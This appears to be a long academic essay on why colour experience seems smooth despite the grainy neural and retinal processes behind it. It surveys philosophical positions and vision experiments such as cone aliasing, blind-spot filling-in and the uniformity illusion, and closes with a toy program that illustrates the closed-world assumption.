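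How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search was. Failing to find an elephant in a kitchen is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but failing to find a flea is not. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a state has parts, and let s be the chance that the search finds parts if they exist. If the search never reports parts that are not there, then after a failed search the probability that the state has parts is

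p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the prior probability of parts, p, is 0.5, and s is the probability that a search would find parts if they existed. If s is 0.95, a failed search lowers the probability of parts to about 5 per cent, so "no parts" is a sensible conclusion. If s is 0, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because the search could not have found anything. On the unrepresented-grain reading, s is close to 0 when a person attends to her own visual state and tries to find the cells. If her brain had the information that s was this low, it could discount the failure. If it instead treats the search as reliable, perhaps because attention is usually quite good at finding speckles on walls, it will arrive at R(no grain) by reasoning that is sound except for the value of s.

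Missing information therefore has a specific role here too, and again it is information about the system's own limits. But pink does not seem to need searching before it looks smooth. A wall looks evenly pink at a glance, before the question of parts comes up. The appearance also persists after a person learns about neurons, just as the woman still looks headless after somebody explains the trick. If the visual system infers smoothness from a failed search, it must do so quickly and without using what the person knows. Such an inference would differ little from a default. The difference would be easier to see in a machine, where an engineer could switch off the search.

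### Seeming as judging

A more radical proposal is that there is less to explain. Thompson (1999), in *Filling-in*, quotes Dennett's claim from *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that there is "no such phenomenon as really seeming" over and above judging that something is the case. If Dennett is right, pink's seeming smooth to someone is the same thing as their judging that it is smooth, so a full explanation of the judgement also fully explains the seeming.

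Thompson thinks this is wrong, because seeing something as pink differs from visually judging that it is pink. Familiar illusions appear to support him. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them and is sure they are equal.

Dennett has an answer, but it stretches the word "judging". In his discussion of apparent motion, the brain reaches an interpretation of what happened independently of the person's opinion. If interpretations of that sort count as judgements, then the person judges that the lines are equal while her visual system judges that they are not. That seems a reasonable description of the illusion, but it is then not obvious how Dennett's position differs from Thompson's view that seeing involves something besides what the person judges.

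Dennett's view does not close the gap between lacking information about parts and judging that there are none. A person who lacks the information might make no judgement at all. Something has to produce the judgement, and the obvious candidates are a default and a failed search. Dennett's view does make smoothness easier to explain, since a default only has to produce a judgement and not a further appearance as well.

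### Whether the appearance needs something smooth

All of this treats apparent smoothness as a matter of what the brain represents. Many philosophers would object that when an even pink appears to someone, the smoothness is right there in her experience, and a fact about what her brain does or does not represent cannot put it there. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a person sees an even pink, smoothness appears to her.
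2. The smoothness that appears is a property of her experience, and not only of the surface that her experience represents.
3. Her experience has whatever properties it appears to have.
4. So her experience is smooth.
5. Nothing that consists of a great many separate parts is smooth.
6. So her experience does not consist of a great many separate parts, as a brain process does.

Lockwood is best known in this debate for attacking the suggestion that experience seems smooth because introspection has limited resolution, much as a newspaper photograph looks continuous because the eye does. He accepts that this would help if introspection were an inner eye. But he argues that resolution is a feature of a causal chain that carries information from an object to a representation of it, and that no such chain connects the mind to itself. He compares introspection to watching tennis on television and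 shifting attention from the players to the image on the screen to check the contrast, which the viewer can do without a second television.

He adds that an inner representation would not help even if there were one. Suppose that the brain has a state M that represents its visual state and leaves out the grain. M also consists of cells and signals, so we would still have to explain why its own grain does not show up. If the explanation is that a further state represents M without its grain, the same question arises about that state.

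This is a strong argument against explaining smoothness by adding an inner picture. The unrepresented-grain reading adds no such picture, since it depends on the visual state's grain not being represented. The regress also assumes that a person is aware of M's own make-up. If M affects her experience only through what it represents, M's grain cannot show up in her experience, and the regress stops at M. The same could be true of the original visual state, in which case the regress need not reach M at all.

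Lockwood would reject that, because he starts from the premise that awareness reveals the intrinsic nature of part of the brain. On his view, consciousness can only select from what is already present in the brain, so he has to find something there that is not grainy. He considers large-scale features, such as the liquidity of water, but says that they depend entirely on what the small parts are doing, and that we perceive them as large-scale only because a representation comes in between. He also considers new fields that arise from brain activity. For example, a ring of separate electrical centres might generate a continuous field that matches an unbroken circle in experience. He does not believe this happens, since no known field is perfectly smooth and quantum mechanics seems to rule one out.

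Lockwood's own solution uses quantum mechanics in another way. Physicists can describe the same system through different sets of measurable quantities, called observables, and he holds that none of these sets is more basic than the others. If so, the brain has no bottom level of structure. He suggests that consciousness corresponds to one set of observables and that a particular shade corresponds to particular values of them. The neuroscientist and the person having the experience are like two people looking at different cuts through a block of wood, one showing rings and the other wavy lines.

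If this is right, premise 5 is false, because a state with many parts under one description may have none under another. But if all levels of description have equal status, consciousness could just as well have corresponded to a very grainy one. Lockwood has to posit that consciousness has a preferred set in which pink is smooth, and he admits that nobody knows which set that is. So the theory allows for smooth experience but doesn't explain why people have it.

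### Sellars's world of processes

Sellars accepted the whole argument and concluded that science needs something smooth in its inventory of what exists. He considered three ways to add it, which Landy sets out. Colour could be a state of an immaterial mind, a new kind of state that emerges in a complex physical system, or a non-physical particular that exists alongside the brain. Sellars's objection to emergence, that the added colours would have no effects, applies to all three. The three theories also don't explain why a colour accompanies a brain state at all.

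Sellars blamed this on the distinction between things and their states, and proposed to replace both with *absolute processes*, an idea from the philosopher C. D. Broad. An absolute process happens without anything doing it. "It is raining" describes such a process because no "it" does the raining, whereas "Socrates runs" describes something Socrates does. Sellars suggested that the world ultimately consists of absolute processes. We would then abstract particles from processes, much as a mathematician might treat a point as the limit of ever shorter lines. Sensing pink would also be a process, and since it would not consist of colourless particles, it could be pink through and through.

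Because particles and colours would both derive from processes, colours could also have effects. Sellars distinguishes two senses of "physical". Anything in the causal order is physical in the broad sense, but only what could also exist in a world without sensation is physical in the narrow sense. Rocks are physical in both senses, while pink processes are physical only in the broad sense.

If pink processes affect neurons, the physics that works for rocks should fail somewhere in the brains of people looking at ice cubes. Sellars saw his proposal as making conceptual room for a science that would account for this, and left the details to future scientists. This is a large commitment to make to explain smoothness if a simpler account of the appearance is available.

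In *Sellars without homogeneity*, Rubenstein argues for Sellars's conclusion from other premises that Sellars accepted, without relying on smoothness. A successful explanation of apparent smoothness would therefore remove Sellars's best-known reason for the conclusion but would not affect Rubenstein's argument. *Perception naturalised* (2017) partially defends Sellars's policy of moving sensible qualities out of physical objects, concentrating on the causal analysis of perception that the policy depends on.

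### Representing smoothness without being smooth

The most common reply to the argument is to deny premise 2. On this view, the pink surface appears smooth because of what the experience represents. Roelofs attributes versions of this proposal to Clark (1989), in *The particulate instantiation of homogeneous pink*, and to Daniel Stoljar (2001).

Dennett makes the general point with an experiment on apparent motion. Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a spot of one colour and then, a short distance away, a spot of another. People saw a single spot that moved across and changed colour about halfway. Dennett claims that the appearance of continuous motion is no evidence that the brain produces a series of intermediate frames, like a film, though he does not rule out that it could. Separate parts can represent continuous motion, as the words do in the sentence "The moon goes round the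 earth in an elliptical orbit".

Roelofs reports two doubts about this reply. The first, from Torin Alter and Yujin Nagasawa, is that experience itself seems smooth, not just the things it represents. The second is that a representation of something smooth need not seem smooth, as the sentence "space is infinitely divisible" shows.

The sentence shows that representing smoothness is not enough for smoothness to appear. But it is a weak objection, because the sentence differs from a visual experience in nearly every respect that Metzinger's other constraints describe. For example, it does not present anything as here and now, and nobody mistakes it for the thing it represents. Representing smoothness might still be enough in a state that is already a conscious sensory experience.

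Alter and Nagasawa's complaint is harder to assess, because it rests on what introspection finds. Dennett holds that people can introspect only the content of their representations, never the features of the medium. Metzinger thinks this is too sweeping. But even if people can sometimes notice features of the medium, someone who tries to attend to her experience of a pink wall, rather than to the wall, will mostly end up attending to the pink on the wall again. It is hard to see how she could establish that there are two smooth things and not one.

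The reply raises a problem for the unrepresented-grain reading. If the surface is represented as smooth, the system has R(no grain), and missing information alone does not produce that. A defender who uses the reply to avoid needing a smooth bearer therefore has to add something like the default rule. She could instead follow Hooker and say that the system merely fails to represent parts. She would then need neither a smooth bearer nor a default, but Sellars and many others would accuse her of leaving out what they wanted explained.

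### Whether introspection can be wrong about smoothness

In his reply to Sellars, Rosenthal instead disputes premise 3, arguing that sensations can appear uniform to introspection without being uniform. His argument relies on his theory that each mental quality has a place in a space of similarities and differences. *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (Rosenthal, 2025) restates the underlying idea that we can describe mental qualities objectively through their relations to one another, without having to describe each one by its intrinsic nature.

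A table of distances between towns can fix where each town lies relative to the others without containing anything about their streets. If introspection works from something like such a table, it will treat red as a single entry, whatever goes on inside the neural state. This could explain why red seems simple, but inferring from the table that the towns have no streets would be Hooker's mistake.

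Rosenthal thinks Sellars wrongly assumed that a quality's place in the space also reveals what the quality is like in itself, and that he did so because he took sensations to be always conscious. Landy rejects this diagnosis, partly because Sellars spent much of his career attacking the idea that the mind is simply given to itself as it is. Landy's own answer to Rosenthal is that we can represent objects only as homogeneous. He draws on Kant's reply to Johann August Eberhard, a critic who held that parts too small to perceive are no longer appearances. Kant answered that finer senses would perceive these parts in the same basic way, and gave the example of the invisible magnetic matter that people inferred from the movement of iron filings.

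Even if the Kantian premise is granted, it may be too weak to rule out grain. In its general form, the premise is that every part of an object must have some quality or other, such as colour, sound or resistance to pressure, to use Landy's examples. A mosaic meets this condition, and a brain would seem to meet it too, if each of its cells has some quality. Homogeneity in this sense is compatible with any amount of grain. The stronger claim that all the parts of the pink are alike does conflict with grain, but the general argument does not establish that claim.

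Derk Pereboom, whom Roelofs mentions briefly, goes further than Rosenthal by suggesting that introspection may represent experiences as having qualities that nothing has. This is a form of illusionism, the view that consciousness does not have the special properties it seems to have. Applied to smoothness, it would mean that introspection wrongly represents the experience of pink as smooth. A representationalist like Clark does not need to say that introspection is wrong, since on that view it is the surface that appears smooth.

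Critics often reply that people cannot be wrong about how things appear to them, because the appearance is all there is to the experience. Roelofs has some sympathy with this. The illusionist also posits a representation of experience, which looks like the inner picture that Lockwood attacked. She can again answer that this representation contributes only its content. But she still has to explain why that content is "no parts", so she needs a default or a failed search as much as the representationalist does.

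### The same problem for panpsychists

Constitutive panpsychists think that the most basic physical things are conscious and that their tiny experiences make up human experiences. They often reject ordinary materialism on the grounds that having an experience reveals its nature. This leaves them with an awkward version of the grain problem, because they must explain why a person notices none of the trillions of smaller experiences that make up her own. David Lewis used a similar thought to reject the idea that experience reveals its nature. He argued that if nothing essential about the qualities of experience were hidden, qualities that seem simple would be simple.

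Roelofs wants to keep most of that idea but deny premise 1. The argument depends on two senses of "appears". A speech may appear beautiful only until the listener thinks it over and finds it sugary, whereas a straight stick in water goes on looking bent however long one thinks about it. Roelofs accepts that experience cannot mislead people in the way the stick does, but holds that they can easily misinterpret it, as the listener did the speech. Smoothness would then be a natural misinterpretation of an experience that never strictly appeared smooth.

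*Confusion*, in a sense that goes back to Leibniz, makes the misinterpretation tempting. Two experiences are confused for a person if she cannot tell them apart by attending to one without the other. An inexperienced coffee drinker may have the same sensations of bitterness and aroma as an expert but experience them as a single flavour. Roelofs suggests that this happens to all the tiny experiences in a brain, because the brain as a whole can respond to whether a neuron fires but not to which ions did what inside it. He calls an experience "pseudo-smooth" when its components contribute to its quality without standing out as parts. The headless woman illustrates the step from pseudo-smooth to smooth.

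Some confusion would be almost impossible to detect. A person might be unable to separate the sensation in a pain from its unpleasantness until she had experienced the sensation alone, as people with the condition pain asymbolia do. If she later recovered, she might then be able to pick out the sensation in ordinary pains. Nobody could arrange a similar comparison for the experience of an ion, if there is such a thing.

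There is no independent evidence for these tiny experiences, and Roelofs does not explain in the paper why experiences that the brain cannot tell apart should blend. But the proposal is useful even to people who reject panpsychism. Lockwood assumes that awareness reveals the nature of the brain state itself, which seemed to rule out any appeal to missing information. Roelofs accepts something close to that assumption and still explains apparent smoothness by the limits on what the brain can extract about its own small-scale events. Roelofs holds that the grain is in the experience but goes unnoticed, whereas on the unrepresented-grain reading it belongs to the vehicle and is not part of the experience.

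### Where the disagreement lies

The parties divide over the steps of the argument as follows:

| Position | Response to the argument for a smooth bearer | What it still has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sellars, Landy | Accept it, and replace particles with processes | Where the processes affect the brain |
| Lockwood | Deny that having many parts rules out smoothness | Why consciousness selects a smooth description |
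| Dennett, Clark | Deny that the smoothness belongs to the experience | Why the content is "no parts" and not merely silent about parts |
| Rosenthal, Pereboom | Deny that experience must be as it appears | Why introspection presents it as smooth |
| Hooker, Roelofs | Deny that smoothness strictly appears | Why so many people are convinced that it does |

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether smoothness belongs to the experience or only to what the person sees. Both sides appeal to introspection, but people might not be able to tell a smooth experience from an experience of something smooth by introspecting. Experiments on what people can find out about the grain of their senses will not settle it either, since Sellars could accept any result and still insist that the pink has to be somewhere.

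The objection that missing information is not enough to explain smoothness can be met, but only with an assumption about how the visual system handles what it does not represent. If experience appears smooth by default, or because a search for grain fails, then giving the system usable information about its own resolution should weaken the appearance, much as a cue that print is out of focus makes it look blurred instead of grey.

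## Experiments on whether people can perceive the grain of their own senses

The most direct test of the unrepresented-grain reading would be to give a person usable information about the grain of her own sensory state. This is hard to do, but the reading makes two predictions that existing experiments can address.

The first prediction is that experience stays smooth when the density of sensory sampling changes. If a sparser set of receptors indicates the same pink, the person should see an equally smooth pink. The second prediction is that grain disrupts smoothness only if it changes what the system represents. The person should then see a false pattern, such as stripes or speckles, rather than the receptors themselves.

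The experiments can count against the reading, but results that fit it do little to favour it over rivals such as Sellars's view.

### Sparse receptors and even colour

Cones, the receptors for colour and daylight vision, are packed most densely in the fovea, the small central region of the retina that people point at whatever they are looking at. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) notes that cone density drops by more than a factor of ten within the central few tens of degrees. (One degree is about the width of a centimetre at arm's length.) *Resolution limit of the eye* reports that resolution for red and green falls by a factor of 4.9 between the centre of gaze and a point 10 degrees away, compared with 2.3 for black and white.

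Yet a plain painted wall does not look finely pink in the middle and coarsely pink towards the edges. This everyday observation is not an experiment, but it is probably the most direct evidence for the first prediction, because receptor density changes without a change in the colour.

Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, ran natural scenes through a model of human contrast and colour sensitivity. He found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between central and peripheral vision, apart from the periphery's coarser spatial scale. If he is right, sparse receptors can signal that a region is pink about as well as dense ones, and the brain does not have to invent colour for the periphery.

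Bertamini, Oletto and Contemori (2024), in *The Role of Uniform Textures in Making Texture Elements Visible*, studied an illusion in which a regular grid has small extra lines at its corners. People see these lines near the point they are looking at, but farther out they see only the grid, so a uniform texture looks non-uniform. The limits of peripheral vision do show up here, but as a simpler pattern whose contours still look sharp. This is what one would expect if the visual system treats lines it fails to register as absent, which is the default rule that the unrepresented-grain reading needs.

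Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, removed the colour itself. They put 160 people in virtual-reality headsets and let them look around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no task. On the last of five trials, the scene gradually lost its colour over five seconds, except for a circle that followed the person's gaze. It stayed that way for eight seconds. The share of people who failed to notice depended on the size of the circle, with 40 people tested at each size:

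| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

In a second experiment, 20 people actively looked for the change, and on average they still missed it when the colour disappeared only beyond about 37.5 degrees.

These results do not show that colour seems to fill the visual field regardless of what the cones are doing, because Cohen and colleagues changed the scenes, not the density of sampling. They also argue that the layout of the retina does not explain what they found. The periphery still has roughly 4,000 cones per square millimetre, and everyone in the first experiment could see that colour was missing once it was pointed out. Inattention is the likelier reason they missed it at first. It is unclear whether, before it was pointed out, people went on experiencing colour that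 was no longer there or experienced grey without noticing.

Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, suggest that memory of a familiar place supplies the missing colour. They had 12 people study five scenes and then turn their heads towards a view that had lost its peripheral colour. Each person had one critical trial. Two of the six people who had just seen an adjacent part of the scene noticed the loss (33 per cent), compared with none of the six who had seen a grey image. If the preview made no difference, there would still be a 23 per cent chance (15 in 66) that both people who noticed were in the first group. The direction of the difference is also a little awkward for the hypothesis, since people whose memory was filling in colour might be expected to notice the loss less often.

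### Where there are no receptors at all

The retina has no receptors at the blind spot. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's choices reflect that what they see there is partly inferred. Participants looked at a central cross while two striped discs appeared, one on each side. 3D shutter glasses showed each disc to only one eye. Some discs had a small patch in the middle where the stripes ran at right angles to the rest, and participants had to pick the disc without a patch. If the patch fell inside the blind spot, they could not see it, and the disc's stripes looked unbroken.

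When a patch was visible, people in the first experiment chose correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. In other trials, both discs looked continuous but one lay on a blind spot. The better choice was then the disc outside the blind spot, because only the other one could be hiding a patch. The analysis covered 100 people in five experiments. On these trials, in the four experiments that asked for the continuous disc, people were instead 13.8 per cent more likely to choose the one on the blind spot. In the remaining experiment they had to pick the disc *with* a patch, and they favoured the disc outside the blind spot by 7.7 per cent. People showed a much weaker preference at control positions elsewhere in the outer half of each eye's visual field.

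So a disc can look complete even though no receptors cover its middle. This extreme case fits the first prediction, although it involves a pattern of stripes rather than a simple quality such as pink.

The bias itself is harder to interpret. Ehinger and colleagues conclude that people must have at least implicit information about whether a percept comes from the blind spot. In terms of the four grades of access, the gap clearly affects what people choose, but it is less clear that anyone uses information about it, because using it sensibly would have led them to the other disc. One explanation the researchers consider, which they describe as speculative, needs no information about the percept's source. If the brain predicts that the stripes continue, nothing inside the blind spot can contradict the prediction, so the filled-in signal may contain less noise and seem more convincing.

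The centre of the fovea has no rods, the receptors that work in very dim light, so it becomes a second blind spot at night. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports overconfidence there too. By contrast, as the title of *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* states, people have low confidence about the hidden part of an object when something in front visibly covers it. The visual system fills in what is missing in both cases, but only the covered object comes with a sign that information is missing. That matches the default rule's exception for information about the system's own limits. The comparison is only suggestive because it draws on different experiments.

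The rule itself has more direct support. If an apparatus holds the border of a green spot inside a yellow area perfectly still on the retina, the green fades within seconds and the person sees uninterrupted yellow. *Inattentive Perception, Time, and the Incomprehensibility of Consciousness* (2022) points out that colour-selective neurons in monkeys keep responding to the green when this happens. If human neurons do the same, the yellow does not result from a lack of signals inside the spot. The visual system seems to extend the colour at the last border it registered until it reaches another border.

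This process can produce a positive signal rather than just leave a gap unnoticed. When a person stares at the centre of a large textured area, holes in the outer part of the texture soon fill in. If the texture then disappears, phantom texture appears where the holes were. In *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007) found that these phantoms interfered with the detection of real texture much as a real signal would, and that they transferred from one eye to the other, so they must arise in the cortex. This counts somewhat against Dennett's suspicion that the brain merely ignores such gaps.

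### The uniformity illusion

A related illusion affects much larger areas. Otten and colleagues (2017), in *The Uniformity Illusion*, asked people to stare at the centre of a screen whose outer region differed from the middle, and to click if the whole screen came to look uniform. Twenty people took part in seven experiments, with about ten in each. The experiments varied shape, orientation, luminance, shade, motion, the identity of letters or the regularity of a pattern, and the illusion occurred with all of them.

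The experiment with plain blue areas comes closest to Sellars's pink. When the outer region was 20 per cent more luminous than the middle, people reported a uniform screen on 96 per cent of trials, after 0.8 seconds on average. When it was 70 per cent more luminous, they did so on 51 per cent of trials, after 2.7 seconds. So people can see one even shade even when the signals reaching the brain from the two regions differ. This supports the idea behind the first prediction more than the prediction itself, since the researchers varied the light and not the density of the cones.

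People might have clicked without seeing a change, so an eighth experiment asked them what the outer letters were. When the outer letters were mixed and the centre was empty, people said the outer letters were all Xs on 1 per cent of trials. With Xs in the centre, this rose to 81 per cent. Their average confidence was then 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, about the same as when the outer letters really were Xs.

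Otten and colleagues left open whether people see uniformity in this illusion or just fail to register a difference. Beatson and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Otten's group, which used colour and size. Once participants reported the illusion, the experimenters changed the centre to match the original outer region, so that the screen was uniform. Many participants still saw the outer region in its illusory colour or size for a while. Failing to register a difference would not explain this, because there was no longer any difference to register. So at least some apparent uniformity involves a positive representation, and Hooker's report that he found only a gap when he examined his concept of colour does not cover these cases.

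The brain retains the original information during the illusion. Staring at tilted lines makes later lines look tilted the other way. Suárez-Pinilla, Seth and Roseboom (2018), in *The Illusion of Uniformity Does Not Depend on the Primary Visual Cortex*, found that this after-effect followed the orientation actually shown in the periphery, even when people had long been reporting that the periphery looked like the centre. The true orientation still affected what they saw next, although they could not report it. The unrepresented-grain reading requires the same to be true of grain, but orientation here is a property of the stimulus rather than of the senses.

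### Stripes finer than the cones

Testing the second prediction requires a case in which the grain of the retina makes a visible difference. The eye's optics usually prevent this by blurring away detail too fine for the cones, as *The Invisible Cone Mosaic* explains. Williams (1985), in *Aliasing in Human Foveal Vision*, avoided the blur with a laser interferometer, which forms light and dark fringes directly on the retina.

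The spacing of the cones limits how fine the fringes can be for the cones to register them correctly. Near the centre of the fovea, neighbouring cones are about 3 micrometres apart, so in a honeycomb arrangement the rows are 3 × √3/2, or about 2.6, micrometres apart. One degree of visual angle covers roughly 290 micrometres of retina, so it contains about 112 rows. Each cycle of the fringes has a light bar and a dark bar, so it needs at least two rows. The limit is therefore about 56 cycles per degree, close to the usual figure of 60.

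Finer fringes do not simply disappear. *Sub-Nyquist artefacts and sampling moiré effects* gives the general rule that frequencies above half the sampling rate fold over into false lower ones. Take a round figure of 120 rows per degree and fringes of 110 cycles per degree. The light at row number *k* then varies as

cos(2π × 110*k*/120) = cos(2π*k* − 2π × 10*k*/120) = cos(2π × 10*k*/120).

The last expression is what fringes of 10 cycles per degree would produce. Apart from contrast, the cones respond identically to both, so nothing later in the visual system could tell them apart from a single still image. Other frequencies work in the same way:

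| Fringes on the retina (cycles per degree) | Pattern across the rows of cones (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 120 | None, because every row receives the same light |

In the experiment, observers could no longer see the regular bars above about 60 to 70 cycles per degree. They instead reported something like zebra stripes, centred on the line of sight. The stripes were wavy, whereas the calculation gives straight bars, presumably because real cones form a two-dimensional and slightly irregular array. According to Williams (1988), Byram had seen such a pattern in 1944 and suspected that the cones were responsible, but the later measurements gave the first direct evidence. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* notes that in peripheral vision, people can see fine vertical stripes as horizontal ones.

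The zebra stripes are the clearest known case of grain entering content as a false pattern. They also show that decodability differs from report, since Williams could use them to estimate the spacing and regularity of the cones, while the people who saw them saw stripes rather than cones. Because the stripes follow the gaze, an attentive observer might guess that they arise in her own eye, but she would be inferring this from how they move, not seeing her cones.

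However, the support for this reading is limited. Any theory on which cones sample light predicts the stripes. The relevant finding is that observers did not describe a mosaic of separate points, since such descriptions would have been strong evidence against the reading. One case where smoothness fails in the predicted way also cannot show that it fails *only* in that way.

### Beating the limit

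Experiments that measure how well people see at the scale of single cones add a complication. In *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin*, people identified the orientation of a tiny letter E while researchers filmed their retinas. When the letter was flashed for 3 milliseconds, acuity matched the limit set by each person's own cones. At 80 milliseconds, people could exceed that limit because small eye movements had moved the image across about two cones. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* also found acuity beyond the limit, and acuity was better in people with denser cones.

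To benefit from the sliding image, the visual system must combine signals from different cones over time in a way that suits the cones' positions. It might use information about its own grain to do this, but the right combination could also be built into the connections between cells, without anything that represents the spacing of the cones. If the visual system does represent the spacing, only the weaker form of the reading remains possible, on which the grain is missing from what people can attend to. Participants in these experiments did not have to report how smooth anything looked, so the results do not show whether differences in cone density between people affect how smooth things look to them.

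### Single cones and geometric hallucinations

Researchers can use a beam small enough to hit one cone to study what a single element of the vehicle contributes. Hofer and colleagues reported in 2005 that tiny flashes of one wavelength varied in apparent colour, with some looking white, and that cone type alone could not explain the variety. A change in wavelength can affect a single cone in the same way as a change in brightness, so colour vision depends on comparing cones of different types. The visual system therefore assigns a colour to each flash from very little information. Here too, the grain affects what people see, but they see a coloured dot and don't perceive the grain itself.

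Bressloff and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the structure of the cortex can also become visible in this indirect way. People who take hallucinogenic drugs often see tunnels, spirals, cobwebs and honeycombs. The visual cortex contains a distorted map of the visual field, in which a point at distance *r* from the centre and at angle *θ* lies roughly at (log *r*, *θ*). If activity in the cortex forms straight parallel bands without input from the eyes, bands of constant log *r* correspond to rings in the visual field, bands of constant *θ* to rays, and slanting bands to spirals. The mathematical model derives the bands from assumptions about how cells in the cortex connect to one another.

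If the proposal is correct, people see a consequence of how their cortex is laid out and experience it as shapes in front of them. But a band of activity spans many cells, so the hallucinations reflect the cortex's large-scale layout and connections, not the size of its smallest units. They fit the second prediction less closely than the zebra stripes do.

### Reliability is not grain

So far people seem to know remarkably little about their own sensory equipment. Yet perception does use information about how reliable its signals are. Ernst and Banks showed this in 2002 with people who judged the height of a ridge by sight and touch together. When the experimenters made the visual signal noisier, people relied more on touch, in close agreement with the best statistical rule. That rule weights each signal by the inverse of its variance:

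weight of sight = (1/σ²<sub>sight</sub>) / (1/σ²<sub>sight</sub> + 1/σ²<sub>touch</sub>).

Suppose sight indicates 55 millimetres and touch indicates 50, with typical errors (σ) of 2 and 4 millimetres. Sight then gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 54. If noise raises the typical error of sight to 8 millimetres, its weight falls to 0.2 and the combined estimate falls to 51.

People also have some information about how reliable their peripheral vision is. Beatson and colleagues think that "inflation", the popular idea that people overrate what they see in the periphery, is at best part of the reason it seems so rich. In one of their group's experiments, people judged the tilt of a striped patch at the centre of gaze and of another 30 degrees away, then said which judgement was more likely to be right. They tended to trust the central one, although the experimenters had adjusted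 the contrast to make the two equally accurate. Preliminary results from a 2025 conference also showed confidence falling towards the periphery, although people were still too ready to report detecting things there when they were not attending. People had more confidence in the periphery than in the centre when recognising a scene as a beach or a forest, which peripheral vision does well.

People behave as if they know that peripheral vision is poor at fine detail, yet a wall seen from the corner of the eye looks as smooth as one straight ahead. This challenges the suggestion that usable information about a system's own resolution should make qualities look less smooth. Either the suggestion is wrong, or information about reliability is not the kind that reduces apparent smoothness.

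There is good reason to think it is the wrong kind. Suppose the brain estimates the brightness of a patch by averaging *n* cells with independent errors of typical size *s*. The error of the average is *s*/√*n*. A hundred cells with an error of 10 units each give an average with an error of 1 unit, and so do four cells with an error of 2 units each. The brain would treat the two estimates as equally reliable and give them the same weight, although one comes from 25 times as many cells. It could work out the number of cells only if it also knew the error of a single cell. So a system can represent its uncertainty accurately and use it well while having no information about its own grain.

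### Block and Fink on phenomenal precision

One could still object that uncertainty shows up in experience. The philosopher Ned Block holds that experiences themselves can be more or less precise, and that this precision can differ from the precision of what they represent. Fink (2015), in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, reconstructs Block's argument, which draws on an experiment with striped patches. A person looks at a spot between a patch of 22 per cent contrast and one of 28 per cent. The two patches look alike when she attends to the fainter one, but different when she attends to the stronger one.

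When the patches look alike, her perception can be accurate only if its content is loose enough to cover both contrasts, a range of at least 6 percentage points. When she looks straight at a patch and attends to it, the range is nearer 1 point. In Fink's reconstruction, the experience stays roughly as precise even when its content becomes less precise, because a patch she is not attending to can look exactly like one she is attending to. So the content cannot be what makes the experience as precise as it is.

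Fink doubts that the notion of a less precise experience is clear enough for this. Block's example is that experiencing a colour as red is less precise than experiencing it as crimson. But someone who sees a red thing normally also sees a particular shade of red. If that is always so, every colour experience is as specific as it can be, and precision never varies. Precision could vary only if people could experience something as red without experiencing it as any particular shade of red. Fink points out that Block's opponents introduced this possibility to argue against him, so Block cannot easily adopt it. Fink treats this as a reason to ask Block for clarification, not as a refutation.

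Whoever is right, precision in this debate concerns the range of contrasts or shades a single experience could stand for, while grain concerns parts. If someone experienced a wall as red but as no particular red, the wall would look indefinite in colour, but there is no reason it should look speckled. This may be why people can be unsure of what they see in the corner of the eye without finding it any less smooth.

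If Block is right that the precision of an experience can vary independently of its content, a defender of the unrepresented-grain reading cannot simply assume that the smoothness of an experience depends on its content. Fink's objection weakens this challenge, but it is not an argument that appearance always follows what the system represents.

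## Designs for systems that would find their own sensory states simple

The triviality objection to the unrepresented-grain reading is that if a lack of access to grain were enough to make a quality seem simple, almost every device would have qualities that seem simple to it. A thermostat has no information about the circuitry behind its temperature reading, and a cheap camera may have none about the spacing of the cells in its sensor, yet presumably nothing seems smooth to either of them.

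The philosopher Georges Rey raised a more general version of this worry in 1983. He described a program with rules of logic, a method for choosing among hypotheses, a decision theory with some basic preferences, sensors, and a way to act. The program would satisfy most of the definitions of consciousness he found in the scientific literature, but he thought it was obviously not conscious. Muehlhauser (2017), in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, quotes Rey at length and gives this worry as one reason for trying to build such a program.

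A defender can reply that the homogeneity constraint applies only to states that are already conscious, so the thermostat is no counterexample. That protects the interpretation but doesn't explain what the thermostat is missing. A more useful reply builds on Metzinger and Walde's argument that a state is indivisible only relative to a mechanism that reads it. A thermostat's temperature signal goes straight to the switch, and no part of the device can examine the signal or process a question about it. A designer would have to add such a part and a rule for what the system concludes when the examination finds nothing.

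Even with both additions, the system might not be conscious. In *The Logic of Qualia*, McDermott (2014) argues that robots and animals can perceive and act in complicated ways without any experience. He thinks experience also requires the ability to think about one's own perceiving and to distinguish how things seem from how they are.

### One label and three answers

A small program shows how much depends on the rule. Its front end receives three numbers from 0 to 255 for a patch of colour, say red 240, green 150 and blue 180. It assigns the patch to one of 16 categories and passes only that category's label, P, to the back end. The back end can compare P with other labels and respond to typed questions. Someone types "What is P made of?"

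| How the back end handles the question | What comes back | Output |
|---|---|---|
| It can only test whether two labels are the same | Nothing, because it has no operation for this question | No answer |
| It checks whether "P has parts" or "P has no parts" follows from its stored information | Neither follows | "I cannot tell" |
| It looks up P's parts and treats whatever is not on record as nonexistent | An empty list | "It has no parts" |

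All three back ends have the same information about P, so the difference between missing and negative information lies entirely in how they process it. The back end in the last row uses the same default as someone reading a railway timetable, who assumes that a train not listed does not run. Programmers call this default the *closed-world assumption*.

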